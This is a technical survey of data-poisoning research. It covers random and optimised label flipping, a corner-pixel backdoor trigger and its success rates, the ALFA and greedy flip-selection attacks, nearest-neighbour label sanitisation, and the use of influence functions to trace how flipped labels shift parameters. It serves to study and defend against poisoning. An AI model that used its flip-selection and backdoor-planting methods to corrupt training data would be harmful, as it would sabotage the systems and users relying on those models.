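# Data Poisoning Research Beyond Label Flipping: Deep Networks, Stronger Attacks and the Link from Parameters to Behaviour

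## Data poisoning, label flipping and the proposals for further research

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data to harm the model or steer its behaviour. The attacker does not need access to the finished model, because training on the altered data introduces the fault. According to the attack taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST (2025), the first poisoning attacks came from computer security, with a 2006 attack on software that generates signatures for network worms and a 2008 attack on spam filters. Researchers have since poisoned image classifiers, malware detectors and language models. The simplest form of the attack is label flipping, which gives some training examples wrong labels but leaves the examples themselves unchanged. Most work on label flipping concerns small classifiers. Recent authors want to know what happens in deep networks,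 what a more capable attacker could do, and how altered data change a model's parameters.

### A spam filter as an example

A spam filter is trained on old emails, each labelled "spam" or "legitimate". A simple filter uses a fixed list of words and turns each email into a list of numbers, with a 1 for each listed word the email contains and a 0 for each one it lacks. It multiplies each number by that word's weight and adds up the results. The weights are the filter's parameters. If "prize" has a weight of 1.5 and "free" a weight of 0.5, an email with both words and no other listed word scores 2. Logistic regression, a standard method for such filters, converts that score into a spam probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88.

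The loss measures how badly this output fits the label. In logistic regression it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labelled class. If the label on the email is "spam", the loss is −ln 0.88, about 0.13. If the label is "legitimate", the loss is 2.13. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter increases. For the email labelled "spam" it is −0.12 for each of the two weights, so raising either weight by 0.1 would lower the loss by about 0.012. Training averages these gradients over many emails, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this until the average gradient is close to zero. Poisoned emails affect the filter only through this average.

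A deep network has several layers of parameters between input and output, and each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before. Bhargava and Stamp (2025), in *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, describe two common designs. In a multilayer perceptron, every unit connects to every unit in the neighbouring layers. A convolutional network applies small filters across an image to find local patterns, and pooling layers between the filters shrink the result. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, write a deep classifier as φ(x; u) followed by W, where φ transforms the input x using learned parameters u, and W holds the weights of a linear classifier. The spam filter above has only W, since a person fixed the word list in advance. Training a deep network also sets u, so poisoned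 data can change which features the model computes as well as how much each one counts.

### Random and chosen flips

With two classes, flipping a label means swapping it for the other one, but with more classes there are several wrong labels to choose from. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines the flip as a random draw from the remaining labels. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) uses this method on images of handwritten digits and clothing, giving randomly selected training images a random incorrect label and leaving the pixels unchanged.

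Flipping labels at random requires only access to the data, but choosing which labels to flip is harder. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) formulates the choice as a two-level optimisation problem. The outer level looks for the p training examples whose flipped labels best serve the attacker's goal, such as maximising the classifier's error. The inner level trains the model afresh for every candidate set, because the attacker can judge a set of flips only by the model that results from it. An exact search is infeasible because a training set of 1,000 emails offers about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to pick ten of them, and each would need its own training run. Practical attacks therefore look for approximate solutions.

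In an earlier paper, *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022), Lu, Kamath and Yu point out that choosing flips well also requires access to the model and the training procedure, whereas random flips require neither. They add that with more than two classes, the attacker must choose the new label as well as the example, and that there is no clear rule for the best choice when the model's loss has many separate low points, as a deep network's does. Both kinds of flip are old for this field. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) cites work from 2011 in which Biggio and colleagues tried both on support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes with the widest possible margin.

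### What the attacker wants

An indiscriminate attack lowers accuracy in general, for example by making a spam filter misfile all kinds of mail. NIST calls this an availability breakdown because the system is no longer useful to anyone. A targeted attack changes the prediction for one input or one class and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour intact, so that a particular sender's messages get through while the filter otherwise works as before. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a stricter condition, counting a targeted attack as successful only if the model outputs the specific wrong class the attacker chose in advance.

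A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. Khan and Abusaqer plant a very simple backdoor by putting a white square of three by three pixels in the corner of some training images and relabelling those images as class 0. The model should then classify ordinary images correctly and put any image with the square into class 0.

It is safer to define label flipping by what the attacker alters and to state the goal separately. Zhao and colleagues similarly sort attacks by whether they change labels, inputs or both. Khan and Abusaqer, like many authors, treat label flipping as an indiscriminate attack, which is convenient but too narrow. In *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023), Jha, Hayase and Oh plant a backdoor by changing only labels, without putting the trigger into any training image.

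Clean-label attacks, unlike label flipping, alter the input and leave each example with a label that looks correct. The alteration is typically noise too faint for a person to notice. Goldblum and colleagues observe that label flipping is not clean-label but has the advantage of introducing no strange-looking artefacts. A reviewer therefore can't detect the flips from the images alone, but may well find them by checking each image against its label if the right label is obvious to a human, which it often isn't in malware data.

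### What the attacker can change and know

NIST distinguishes between control over training data, labels, the model and the inputs it receives after training. Someone paid to annotate images controls the labels but not the images. Clean-label attacks assume that the attacker controls the images but not the labels, which may be the position of someone who posts pictures online for others to collect and annotate. A backdoor requires control at two points in time, because someone has to insert the trigger into an input once the model is in use. An attacker who can write to the model does not need training data. NIST calls this model poisoning, and it includes parameter corruption, the direct overwriting of a trained model's parameters.

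Studies also differ in whether the attacker adds examples or replaces them. Xu and colleagues explain that indiscriminate attacks usually add poisoned examples to an intact clean set. They consider this more realistic because an outsider rarely controls the data a developer already holds. Targeted attacks usually replace clean examples with altered copies, which keeps the training set's size and class balance unchanged. Replacing examples makes the attacker's task easier because each poisoned example also removes a clean one. Ordinary label flipping is a replacement attack.

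A white-box attacker knows the training data, the model's architecture and the training settings. A black-box attacker knows next to nothing about the system and can at most send it inputs and read the outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge and may, for instance, know the architecture but not the parameters. Much of the literature assumes a white-box attacker. Paudice and colleagues concede that full knowledge is unrealistic but assume it to study the worst case. Xu and colleagues choose the white-box setting to measure the strongest threat a defender could face. The success rates in such papers are therefore for attackers who are probably better informed than most real ones.

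### Measuring the effect

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test examples that a model classifies correctly. Researchers measure the effect of an indiscriminate attack as the drop in clean accuracy between a model trained on the original data and one trained on the poisoned data. Targeted attacks and backdoors are designed to leave clean accuracy unchanged, so researchers instead report the attack success rate, the share of relevant test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted.

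Papers calculate the attack success rate differently. Khan and Abusaqer stamp the trigger on every test image from outside class 0 and count how many the model assigns to class 0. If the model assigns 1,710 of 1,800 such images to class 0, the attack success rate is 95%. Xu and colleagues attack one test image at a time. For models trained from scratch, they train eight from different random starting points and report the fraction that misclassify the image as intended. A rate of 75% would mean that one model fails on three quarters of the triggered images in Khan and Abusaqer's digit experiment, while in the work of Xu and colleagues it can mean that six of eight models fail on a single image. Xu and colleagues also discard cases in which a model trained on clean data already makes the intended error, since these would count as successes without any poison.

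### Two ways to state the amount of poison

The poisoning rate is the share of the whole training set that is poisoned. Khan and Abusaqer and Xu and colleagues use this definition. Lu and colleagues instead divide the number of added poisoned examples by the number of clean ones. If ε is their ratio and λ is the share, then λ = ε/(1 + ε) and ε = λ/(1 − λ). The two figures compare as follows for a clean set of 10,000 examples.

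| Poisoned examples added | Ratio to clean data | Share of the final set |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3% | 2.9% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 50% |
| 30,000 | 300% | 75% |

The share of poison in the final training set and the ratio of poison to clean data are nearly equal when there is little poison, but they differ greatly when there is a lot. A ratio of 100% means that half of the final training set is poison, and only the ratio can exceed 100%. The notation is easy to confuse because Xu and colleagues write ε for the share and Lu and colleagues write ε with a subscript for the ratio, although Lu, Kamath and Yu co-wrote both papers. Flipping labels doesn't change the total number of examples, so flipping 1,000 labels out of 10,000 gives a share of 10% and a ratio of 11.1% to the 9,000 examples that remain correct.

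### What researchers propose to study next

Khan and Abusaqer tested only random flips and one visible trigger, on three classifiers that are not deep. They propose repeating the comparison on convolutional networks and on vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate, to find out whether greater model capacity changes how easily poisoning succeeds or escapes detection. They also call for tests of clean-label attacks, attacks constructed by an optimiser, and adaptive triggers. They suggest evaluating defences on the same benchmark and recording how much each one reduces clean accuracy. Finally, they want more realistic conditions, with unbalanced classes, an attacker who has partial knowledge or controls only part of the training pipeline, and a defender who validates the data before training.

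Bhargava and Stamp flipped labels at random in malware data and included four neural networks among their ten models, so the extension to deep learning has already begun. They suggest studying further models, datasets and learning problems, other classes of attack, defences and the countermeasures to those defences, and "more advanced and targeted label-flipping attacks". They do not define "targeted", which could mean choosing which labels to flip or flipping labels to serve a targeted attack. Either would go beyond their experiment.

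Lu and colleagues compared data poisoning with parameter corruption and found that overwriting parameters does far more damage than poisoning data, even when both move the parameters by comparable amounts. Either existing poisoning attacks are poorly optimised, or there is an intrinsic barrier to producing certain parameters through data. To distinguish between these explanations, they introduced poisoning reachability, which is whether a given amount of poisoned data can make training settle at a given set of parameters. For further work, they also list the usual assumption that the attacker is well informed and the possible effect of more adaptive defences.

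Research on parameter corruption has mostly not explored this connection. In *On the Effect of Bit-Level Parameter Perturbations in Machine Learning*, Raghapur and Stamp (2026) flip individual bits in the stored parameters of classical and neural models. They propose studying whether such tampering can be detected, how other model families respond and how training could make models more robust, but they propose no work on training data. Xu and colleagues come closer, because they describe poisoning as an indirect way of moving a model from its clean parameters to parameters that make it misclassify the target. They also measure how hard a target is to poison, and would like to extend these measures to models that generate images and to foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt to their own tasks.

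The questions about depth, attack strength and parameters depend on one another. Testing a deep network against one attack shows only how it responds to that attack, since a network that keeps its accuracy when labels are flipped at random may still lose it when an attacker chooses which labels to flip. How strong an attack can become depends on which parameters training can reach, because poisoned data affect a model only through training. The effect of poisoning on parameters depends in turn on depth. A deep network learns its features along with its final weights, so a condition that determines which parameters poisoning can produce in a linear classifier may not do so in a deep network.

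## What label flips do to simple classifiers

Flipping labels at random does less damage than one might expect, because the correct label can remain the most common one even when most labels are wrong. Suppose there are seven classes, and 1,000 nearly identical training examples all belong to the same one. If 60% of their labels are flipped, evenly across the six wrong classes, 400 examples keep the correct label and each wrong label appears on only 100. A classifier that predicts the most common label for such inputs is still right.

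In general, if flips are spread evenly over the wrong classes, with c classes and a flip rate p, the true label keeps a share of 1 − p and each wrong label gets p/(c − 1). The true label stays the most common as long as p is below (c − 1)/c, which is 1/2 for two classes, 6/7 (about 86%) for seven and 9/10 for ten. If every flip in a class goes to the same wrong class, that wrong label gets the whole share p, and the limit is 1/2 however many classes there are. In the example, there would be 400 correct labels and 600 identical wrong ones.

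The argument also works for ambiguous inputs, such as a scrawled digit that is a 4 in 70% of cases and a 9 in 30%. The flips change a class's share from s to s(1 − pc/(c − 1)) + p/(c − 1). They multiply every share by the same factor and then add the same amount, so the order of the shares stays the same until the factor reaches zero, which happens exactly at the limit. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) and *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) prove this result for classifiers that estimate the shares and predict the class with the largest one.

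Those proofs assume a classifier that has learned the shares correctly, which random flips make harder. For evenly spread flips, the shrinking factor equals the relative signal strength defined by Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) in *Label Noise*. They bound the extra error of a learner that ignores the noise and minimises its mistakes on the labels it has. The part of the bound that falls with more data is inversely proportional to the factor. In the seven-class example the factor is 0.3, so the learner needs about eleven times as much data for the same guarantee.

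The calculation helps to explain why a support vector machine in Bhargava and Stamp's seven-class malware experiment kept almost all its accuracy at a flip rate of 60%. It does not predict how much accuracy a particular algorithm loses on a finite training set. It predicts no loss below the limit, but many classifiers lose accuracy there. It also does not cover an attacker who concentrates the flips on certain inputs, because the flip rate among those inputs can be far higher than the overall rate.

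### Random flips on three classifiers

Khan and Abusaqer drew 8,000 training and 2,000 test images from each of two collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). Both have ten classes, and each image is a list of 784 pixel values. They trained logistic regression, a linear support vector machine (SVM) and a random forest on each collection. The random forest combines the predictions of 100 decision trees. Each tree uses yes-or-no questions about pixel values to sort an image into a leaf, and the training examples in that leaf determine the tree's prediction. Khan and Abusaqer then flipped 400, 800 or 1,600 training labels at random and retrained each model. These are the accuracies on the unaltered test images.

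| Dataset | Classifier | No flips | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 0.9005 | 0.8765 | 0.8590 | 0.8300 |
| MNIST | Linear SVM | 0.8400 | 0.8125 | 0.8045 | 0.7905 |
| MNIST | Random forest | 0.9475 | 0.9420 | 0.9440 | 0.9400 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Logistic regression | 0.8295 | 0.8105 | 0.7975 | 0.7795 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Linear SVM | 0.7665 | 0.7150 | 0.7005 | 0.7065 |
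| Fashion-MNIST | Random forest | 0.8455 | 0.8385 | 0.8395 | 0.8435 |

At a flip rate of 20%, logistic regression misclassified 141 more of the 2,000 MNIST test images than it did without flips, and the random forest misclassified 15 more. Macro-F1, a score that weights every class equally, fell by nearly the same amounts as accuracy, which suggests that the errors are not confined to a few classes.

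With ten classes, a flip rate of 20% leaves the true label on 80% of the images and puts each wrong label on about 2%. That flip rate is far below the limit of 90%, so the plurality calculation fits the results for the forest but not for the two linear models. One likely reason is that a linear classifier with 784 inputs and ten classes has 7,850 parameters, almost one per training image, which is enough to fit some of the wrong labels. Khan and Abusaqer did not test this explanation, which they could have done by training on more images or by varying the regularisation, the penalty that keeps a model's weights small.

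Accuracy does not always fall as the flip rate rises. The forest did better on MNIST at 10% than at 5%. On Fashion-MNIST its accuracy rose between 5% and 20%, and the SVM did slightly better at 20% than at 10%. The additional wrong labels probably didn't help. These reversals amount to at most a dozen test images, and Khan and Abusaqer used a single random seed, so each figure comes from one selection of flipped labels. A fresh draw of 2,000 test images would typically move an accuracy of 95% by about half a percentage point. The gap between the forest and the linear models is much larger than that. It is less clear which of the two linear models suffers more, and the answer at 20% differs between the datasets.

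The forest's stability has a theoretical explanation. A decision tree picks the question that best separates the classes, often by how much it reduces Gini impurity, a measure of how mixed a group of examples is. For two classes with shares q and 1 − q, Gini impurity is 2q(1 − q). Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2016), in *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise*, proved that random flips at rate p multiply the improvement from every possible question by the same factor, (1 − 2p)², so the best question remains the best. At 20% flips, the factor is 0.36. In the leaves, the majority's lead is multiplied by 1 − 2p, so the majority label stays the same for any p below 1/2.

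The proof covers two classes and assumes many training examples at every branching point. A tree grown on 8,000 images may not have that many near its leaves, and the vote of 100 trees probably explains part of the forest's robustness. The exact result also doesn't hold for entropy, another popular measure of mixture, although the best question stayed the same in Ghosh and colleagues' simulations. Khan and Abusaqer caution that their result does not show that random forests are robust to poisoning in general, and a random forest was the least robust of Bhargava and Stamp's ten models.

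### The backdoor in the same experiment

The random forest withstood random flips best, but it was also the easiest model to backdoor. Khan and Abusaqer's backdoor, the white square in the corner meant to make a model assign an image to class 0, had an attack success rate between 96.7% and 100% for every classifier, dataset and poisoning rate. On MNIST, the forest assigned every test image with the square to class 0 at all three poisoning rates. Its accuracy on clean images stayed between 0.9425 and 0.9480, compared with 0.9475 without poisoning.

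No classifier's clean accuracy on MNIST changed by more than 1.15 percentage points. The largest loss on either dataset was 3.3 points, for the linear SVM on Fashion-MNIST at a rate of 20%. That model put 99.4% of triggered images into class 0. A developer who looked only at clean accuracy would have little reason to suspect most of these models.

The plurality calculation explains the contrast when it is applied only to the images with the square. At the lowest poisoning rate, only 5% of all training images are poisoned, but every image that Khan and Abusaqer stamped carries the label 0, so the flip rate among those images is 100%. A classifier that predicts the most common label for such images will predict 0, as the attacker wants.

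In a linear classifier, the square works like a new word in a spam filter. The corner pixels of a handwritten digit are almost always black, so training can raise the weights that connect them to class 0 with hardly any effect on ordinary images. The backdoor's success rate was already close to its maximum at 5% poisoning, or 400 images. Khan and Abusaqer did not test a lower rate, so the minimum amount of poison this backdoor needs is unknown.

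### Choosing which labels to flip

An attacker who can change only labels can also choose which ones to flip. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011), in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, tried this on two-class SVMs. They generated many candidate sets of flips and kept the one that caused the most test errors. Their method favoured examples that an SVM trained on the original labels classified confidently, and coordinated the flips in the two classes to rotate the boundary between them.

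The SVM's loss shows why an attacker would flip the labels of confidently classified examples. An SVM gives each input x a score f(x) and predicts the class from its sign. Its hinge loss is max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), where the label y is +1 or −1. If a positive example scores 4, flipping its label raises its loss from 0 to 5. If it scores 0.2, the loss rises only from 0.8 to 1.2. Training on the flipped labels can therefore reduce the total loss much more by fitting the first example than the second, which requires a large shift of the boundary.

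Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, treated the choice of which labels to flip as a two-level optimisation problem in which the attacker maximises the SVM's loss on test data. They tried to search exhaustively for the best 20 flips among 300 examples, but there are more than 7 × 10³⁰ combinations, and they gave up after a month on a 12-core workstation.

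Their approximate method, ALFA, solves the easier problem of finding labels that the original SVM fits very badly and a retrained SVM fits well. The reasoning is that such a retrained SVM must be wrong about the original data. ALFA minimises g(S′, f′) − g(S′, f), where S′ is the training set with flipped labels, f is the SVM trained on the original labels, f′ is the SVM trained on S′, and g is the total hinge loss on a dataset plus a penalty on large weights.

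To make this tractable, ALFA lists every example twice, once with each label, and gives each copy a weight between 0 and 1. It then alternates between two standard optimisation steps, fitting the SVM with the weights fixed and adjusting the weights with the SVM fixed. The process settles after five to ten rounds, and ALFA flips the labels of the examples whose wrongly labelled copies have the highest weights. With 300 training examples, this takes about three seconds.

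Xiao, Xiao and Eckert compared ALFA with random flips and with two simple rules, one that flips the labels of the examples nearest to the decision boundary and one that flips those furthest from it. On ten two-class datasets, they measured what share of the labels each method had to flip to push the test error to 50%, which is no better than guessing. They tested linear SVMs and SVMs with an RBF kernel, which can draw curved boundaries. Averaging their figures for 200 training examples over the ten datasets gives the following shares.

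| Type of SVM | Random | Nearest first | Furthest first | ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 41.6% | 70.8% | 27.5% | 27.3% |
| RBF kernel | 26.9% | 62.9% | 17.2% | 11.0% |

An attacker who flips labels at random needs about 1.5 times as many flips as ALFA against a linear SVM, and about 2.5 times as many against an RBF SVM. Flipping the examples nearest the decision boundary is less effective than flipping at random, because these SVMs tolerate errors close to the boundary.

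Xiao, Xiao and Eckert write that ALFA needs the fewest flips for both types of SVM, but their figures support this only for the RBF kernel. Against linear SVMs, flipping the furthest examples worked as well as ALFA on average, and better on four of the ten datasets. On one dataset, of DNA sequences, random flips beat both methods.

The low figures for the RBF kernel are partly due to tiny training sets. The average share of labels ALFA has to flip rises from 8.0% with 100 training examples to 12.6% with 300, while for linear SVMs it falls slightly, from 29.5% to 26.0%. Some of the RBF classifiers were apparently weak before the attack, with error rates of 35% or more, so a few flips were enough to raise their error to 50%.

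Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, extended both the 2011 and the 2012 attacks. They used 500 training examples from each of five datasets and tuned every SVM by cross-validation, so weak classifiers are less of a concern. They report that with 20% of the labels flipped, their four methods came close to 50% error, while random, nearest-first and furthest-first flips hardly reached 30%. The most damaging method, which builds up groups of flips that do more harm together, was also the slowest. Flipping the furthest examples again worked fairly well against linear SVMs and poorly against the RBF kernel.

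A clever search may therefore add little when the model is linear. Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021), in *The Hammer and the Nut*, reached a similar conclusion for attacks that add poisoned examples. They placed the new examples where one class is densest and gave them another class's label. Against SVMs and logistic regression, this did about as much damage as solving the full two-level optimisation problem, and sometimes more. In one test, with logistic regression on photographs of frogs and ships, it took 9 seconds, while the optimisation took 4.7 hours. They also found that linear models with weaker regularisation lost more accuracy, which fits the suspicion that Khan and Abusaqer's linear models had too much freedom to fit wrong labels.

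The chosen-flip experiments on SVMs assume a white-box attacker. This may matter less for linear models, because *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* cites a 2017 label-flipping attack that worked on several types of linear model in a black-box setting. The results are also averages over test sets, so they don't give the minimum number of flips needed to change a particular prediction. Certificates address that question.

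### Repairing labels with nearest neighbours

In *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, Paudice and colleagues developed an attack that chooses which labels to flip, along with a defence. The attack is greedy. At each step, it retrains a linear classifier once for every label not yet flipped, keeps the flip that most increases the loss on separate data, and never reverses it. Flipping 20 labels out of 100 takes 1,810 training runs. With 20% of labels flipped, the classification error rose by a factor of 2.8 on breast-cancer data, 6.0 on images of the digits 1 and 7, and 4.5 on spam. Paudice and colleagues did not test random flips, so these factors do not show how much the choice of labels contributed.

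The defence, label sanitisation, relies on similar inputs usually having the same label. For each training example, it finds the k nearest neighbours, the k other examples with the most similar inputs. If the share of these neighbours with the most common label reaches a threshold between 0.5 and 1, the example receives that label. A damaging flip far from the boundary is easy to detect because correctly labelled examples of its true class surround it.

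Under the 20% attack, the defence brought the error back to about its original level on the cancer and spam data, and close to it on the digits. A larger k worked better when there were many flips, and a smaller one when there were few or none. A higher threshold weakened the defence because it changed fewer labels.

Label sanitisation is a plurality vote in a small neighbourhood, so it works as long as correct labels outnumber wrong ones there. If an example's ten nearest neighbours all belong to its true class and an attacker flips 20% of labels at random, more than half of those neighbours will have the wrong label in only about 0.6% of cases. But an attacker who can flip 20 labels in a set of 100 could choose examples that lie close together. Those in the middle would have only mislabelled neighbours, so the vote would confirm their wrong labels. Paudice and colleagues designed their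 own attack without taking the defence into account, and they leave such coordinated flips to future work, along with less aggressive attacks designed to avoid detection.

The vote can also replace correct labels with wrong ones where the classes overlap. Paudice and colleagues expect these mistakes to affect both classes about equally and do little harm, although they observed a small loss of accuracy when there was no attack. Their expectation seems less likely to hold when one class is much rarer than the other.

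The defender also needs trustworthy data to choose k. Paudice and colleagues call a small clean validation set reasonable for many applications, but theirs contained 100 examples, as many as the training set. A developer with that much clean data could train on it instead.

### Which results depend on linearity or on random flips

Linearity alone does not make a classifier fragile to label flips, though Khan and Abusaqer's results might suggest it does. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) analyses a linear classifier whose weights are the average of all training inputs, with one class counted as positive and the other as negative. Random flips at rate p multiply this average by 1 − 2p in expectation. This shrinks the weights without changing their direction, so with enough data every prediction stays the same for any p below 1/2.

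Logistic regression and SVMs differ from this classifier in their loss. Ghosh and colleagues note that the logistic and hinge losses do not meet a condition that would guarantee tolerance to random flips, and cite a 2010 proof by Long and Servedio that a broad family of convex losses lacks this tolerance. The inputs also matter. Khan and Abusaqer's linear models used raw pixels. Zhu and colleagues instead trained a linear classifier on features from a network that had learned without labels, took no precautions against label noise, and got the best results at the time on CIFAR-N, a benchmark of photographs with human labelling errors.

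The success of attacks that need little computation appears to depend on the classifier being linear. Flipping the furthest examples nearly matched ALFA against linear SVMs but fell well behind it against curved boundaries, which a few well-placed flips can bend locally. Cinà and colleagues likewise restrict their claim to linear classifiers.

The plurality limit and the stability of decision trees depend on the flips being random, and a defence can too. Biggio and colleagues proposed a correction to the SVM's kernel that makes it less sensitive to wrong labels. When Xiao, Xiao and Eckert tested the corrected SVM, it held up against random flips but still lost much of its accuracy to ALFA. None of these studies tried chosen flips on a random forest, so the forest's stability in Khan and Abusaqer's experiment may not hold against an attacker who chooses which labels to flip. The experiments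 with chosen flips used only two classes and at most 500 training examples, so they do not show how much an attacker gains by choosing the flips when there are many classes and far more data.

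## How a flipped label moves a model's parameters

In logistic regression, flipping a training example's label always changes its loss gradient by the same amount, whatever the model has learned so far. Let the label y be +1 or −1, let x be the input's list of numbers, and let w be the weights, so that w·x is the score. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−y w·x)), and its gradient is

−yx / (1 + e^(y w·x)).

Flipping the label replaces y with −y, which makes the gradient +yx / (1 + e^(−y w·x)). The new gradient minus the old one is yx times the sum of 1/(1 + e^(y w·x)) and 1/(1 + e^(−y w·x)). Those two fractions are the probabilities the model gives the two classes, so they add up to 1 and the difference is exactly yx.

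The email with "prize" and "free" had a score of 2, and its gradient for each of the two weights was −0.12 under the label "spam". Flipping the label to "legitimate" changes the gradient to +0.88, a difference of 1, which is the email's entry for each word. If the filter gave the same email a score of −5, both gradients would change, but they would still differ by 1.

*Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness* (Patrini, Nielsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a general reason for this. It splits the logistic loss into a part that is the same for both labels and a part equal to −y w·x/2. The labels therefore affect training only through the average of yx over the training set, and two sets of labels with the same average give the same trained model. For example, if two positive examples have opposite inputs, x and −x, flipping both labels doesn't change the trained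 model.

This average also serves as the weights of a linear classifier, and random flips shrink those weights without changing their direction. In logistic regression, random flips shrink the average but not the part of the loss that doesn't depend on the labels, so they can also change the direction of the weights.

The hinge loss of a support vector machine does not split in this way, so the effect of a flip depends on the current weights. A flip changes the gradient by 2yx if the example's score lies between −1 and 1, and by yx if it lies outside that range.

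If a network computes a score f(x; θ) from parameters θ and uses the logistic loss, flipping an example's label y changes the loss gradient by y times the gradient of the score. In a linear model the gradient of the score is x, but in a deep network it changes as training changes the parameters, so the same flip can push the parameters in different directions early and late in training. With more than two classes, relabelling an example from class A to class B adds the example's features to the gradient for class A's final weights and subtracts them from the gradient for class B's. A matching identity holds for preference data used to train language models.

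### From the gradient to the parameters

Training stops where the gradients of all the examples add up to zero. After one flip, the total gradient at the old weights is yx, so the weights have to move until it is zero again. How far they move depends on the curvature of the loss, which the Hessian H describes. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, and it gives the rate at which the gradient changes as each weight changes. If the weights move by a small amount Δ, the gradient changes by about HΔ. Setting HΔ + yx to zero gives

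Δ ≈ −H⁻¹yx.

The inverse Hessian H⁻¹ is large in directions where the loss is nearly flat, so a given gradient shift moves the parameters furthest in those directions. For several flips, the estimated parameter change is −H⁻¹ times the sum of their yx terms.

Influence functions apply the same reasoning to the removal of a training example. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted them to deep learning in 2017. According to Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, the influence of a training example z on a test example z′ is

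∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where ∇L is the gradient of an example's loss and H is here the average Hessian over the training set. Dividing by the number of training examples gives the predicted change in the loss on z′ if z were removed. The attraction is speed, since the formula needs one trained model, while an exact answer takes a new training run for every example. An attacker could use it to rank candidate flips, and a defender could use it to trace an error back to the data.

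### Ten identical examples

A model with a single weight shows how accurate the estimate is. Suppose we train a logistic regression without regularisation on ten examples, all with x = 1, nine labelled positive and one negative. The model's predicted probability then equals the share of positive labels, 0.9, so its weight is w = ln 9 ≈ 2.197.

Flipping one positive label leaves eight positive and two negative labels. The probability falls to 0.8 and the weight to ln 4 = 1.386. The total curvature at the original weight is 10 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.9 and the gradient shift is 1, so the linear estimate predicts a change of −1/0.9 = −1.111 and a weight of 1.086. The table extends the calculation to five flips. Its last two columns show each model's results on the ten original labels.

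| Flips | Exact weight | Linear estimate | Average loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.197 | 2.197 | 0.325 | 90% |
| 1 | 1.386 | 1.086 | 0.362 | 90% |
| 2 | 0.847 | −0.025 | 0.441 | 90% |
| 3 | 0.405 | −1.136 | 0.551 | 90% |
| 4 | 0 | −2.247 | 0.693 | tie |
| 5 | −0.405 | −3.358 | 0.876 | 10% |

The linear estimate overshoots because it assumes constant curvature, but the curvature rises from 0.9 to 1.6 after the first flip and to 2.5 at a weight of zero. Each further flip therefore moves the weight less than estimated, and the model's prediction changes at the fifth flip instead of the second.

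Three flips remove more than four fifths of the weight without changing any predictions. The loss rises from the first flip, while accuracy stays at 90% and then falls sharply. Parameters can therefore change a lot while behaviour stays the same. In an extreme case, an attacker instead flips the one negative label. All ten labels are then positive, so no finite weight minimises the loss and the weight grows for as long as training continues, but the prediction stays positive.

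An attack can also require a large parameter change. Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, solve linear regression exactly for training data that contain a backdoor. In their formula, halving the trigger's strength doubles its weight, so the weight change has no upper limit. They conclude that the usual assumption that retraining a model on backdoored data changes its parameters only slightly is unjustified.

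### Why influence functions err

Removing a positive example from the set of ten moves the weight from ln 9 to ln 8, a change of 0.118. Flipping its label moved the weight by 0.811, almost seven times as far. The model already fits the example well, so removing it changes the total gradient by only 0.1, whereas flipping its label changes it by 1.

Influence functions estimate the removal effect as 0.111, which is slightly too small. They use the curvature of the full training set, although removing an example also removes its share of the curvature. A Newton step corrects this by using the Hessian of the remaining data. In *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) compare the two methods for logistic regression with normally distributed inputs, d parameters and k randomly removed examples, with d and k both far below the square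 root of the training set's size. When d is much larger than k, their bounds imply that the error of influence functions is roughly √(d/k) times that of the Newton step. They also note that influence functions often get the pattern of changes right but significantly underestimate their size, especially in models with many parameters.

This error does not arise when a label is flipped in logistic regression. The second derivative of the logistic loss is the same for both labels, so a flip leaves the Hessian at the old weights unchanged, and the influence estimate and the Newton step agree. The overshoot in the table occurs instead because the curvature changes as the weight moves.

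Deep networks add several more problems. The formula requires a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that developers rarely train neural networks to convergence, and that their loss often has flat or downward-curving directions. The Hessian may then have no inverse, or the inverse may give a parameter change in the wrong direction. The standard repairs make the calculation possible but change what it estimates. Retraining is also random, so the effect of a single example can be hard to separate from that of a new starting point. Because influence functions are linear, they can miss effects that appear only when many examples change together, as they do in a poisoning attack.

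*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) names two large sources of error in influence functions. One is incomplete convergence. The other is that influence functions describe a model that continues training from its final parameters, while real retraining starts from scratch. In a neural network, they approximate something closer to the result of raising the loss on the removed example while keeping the parameters and outputs near their final values.

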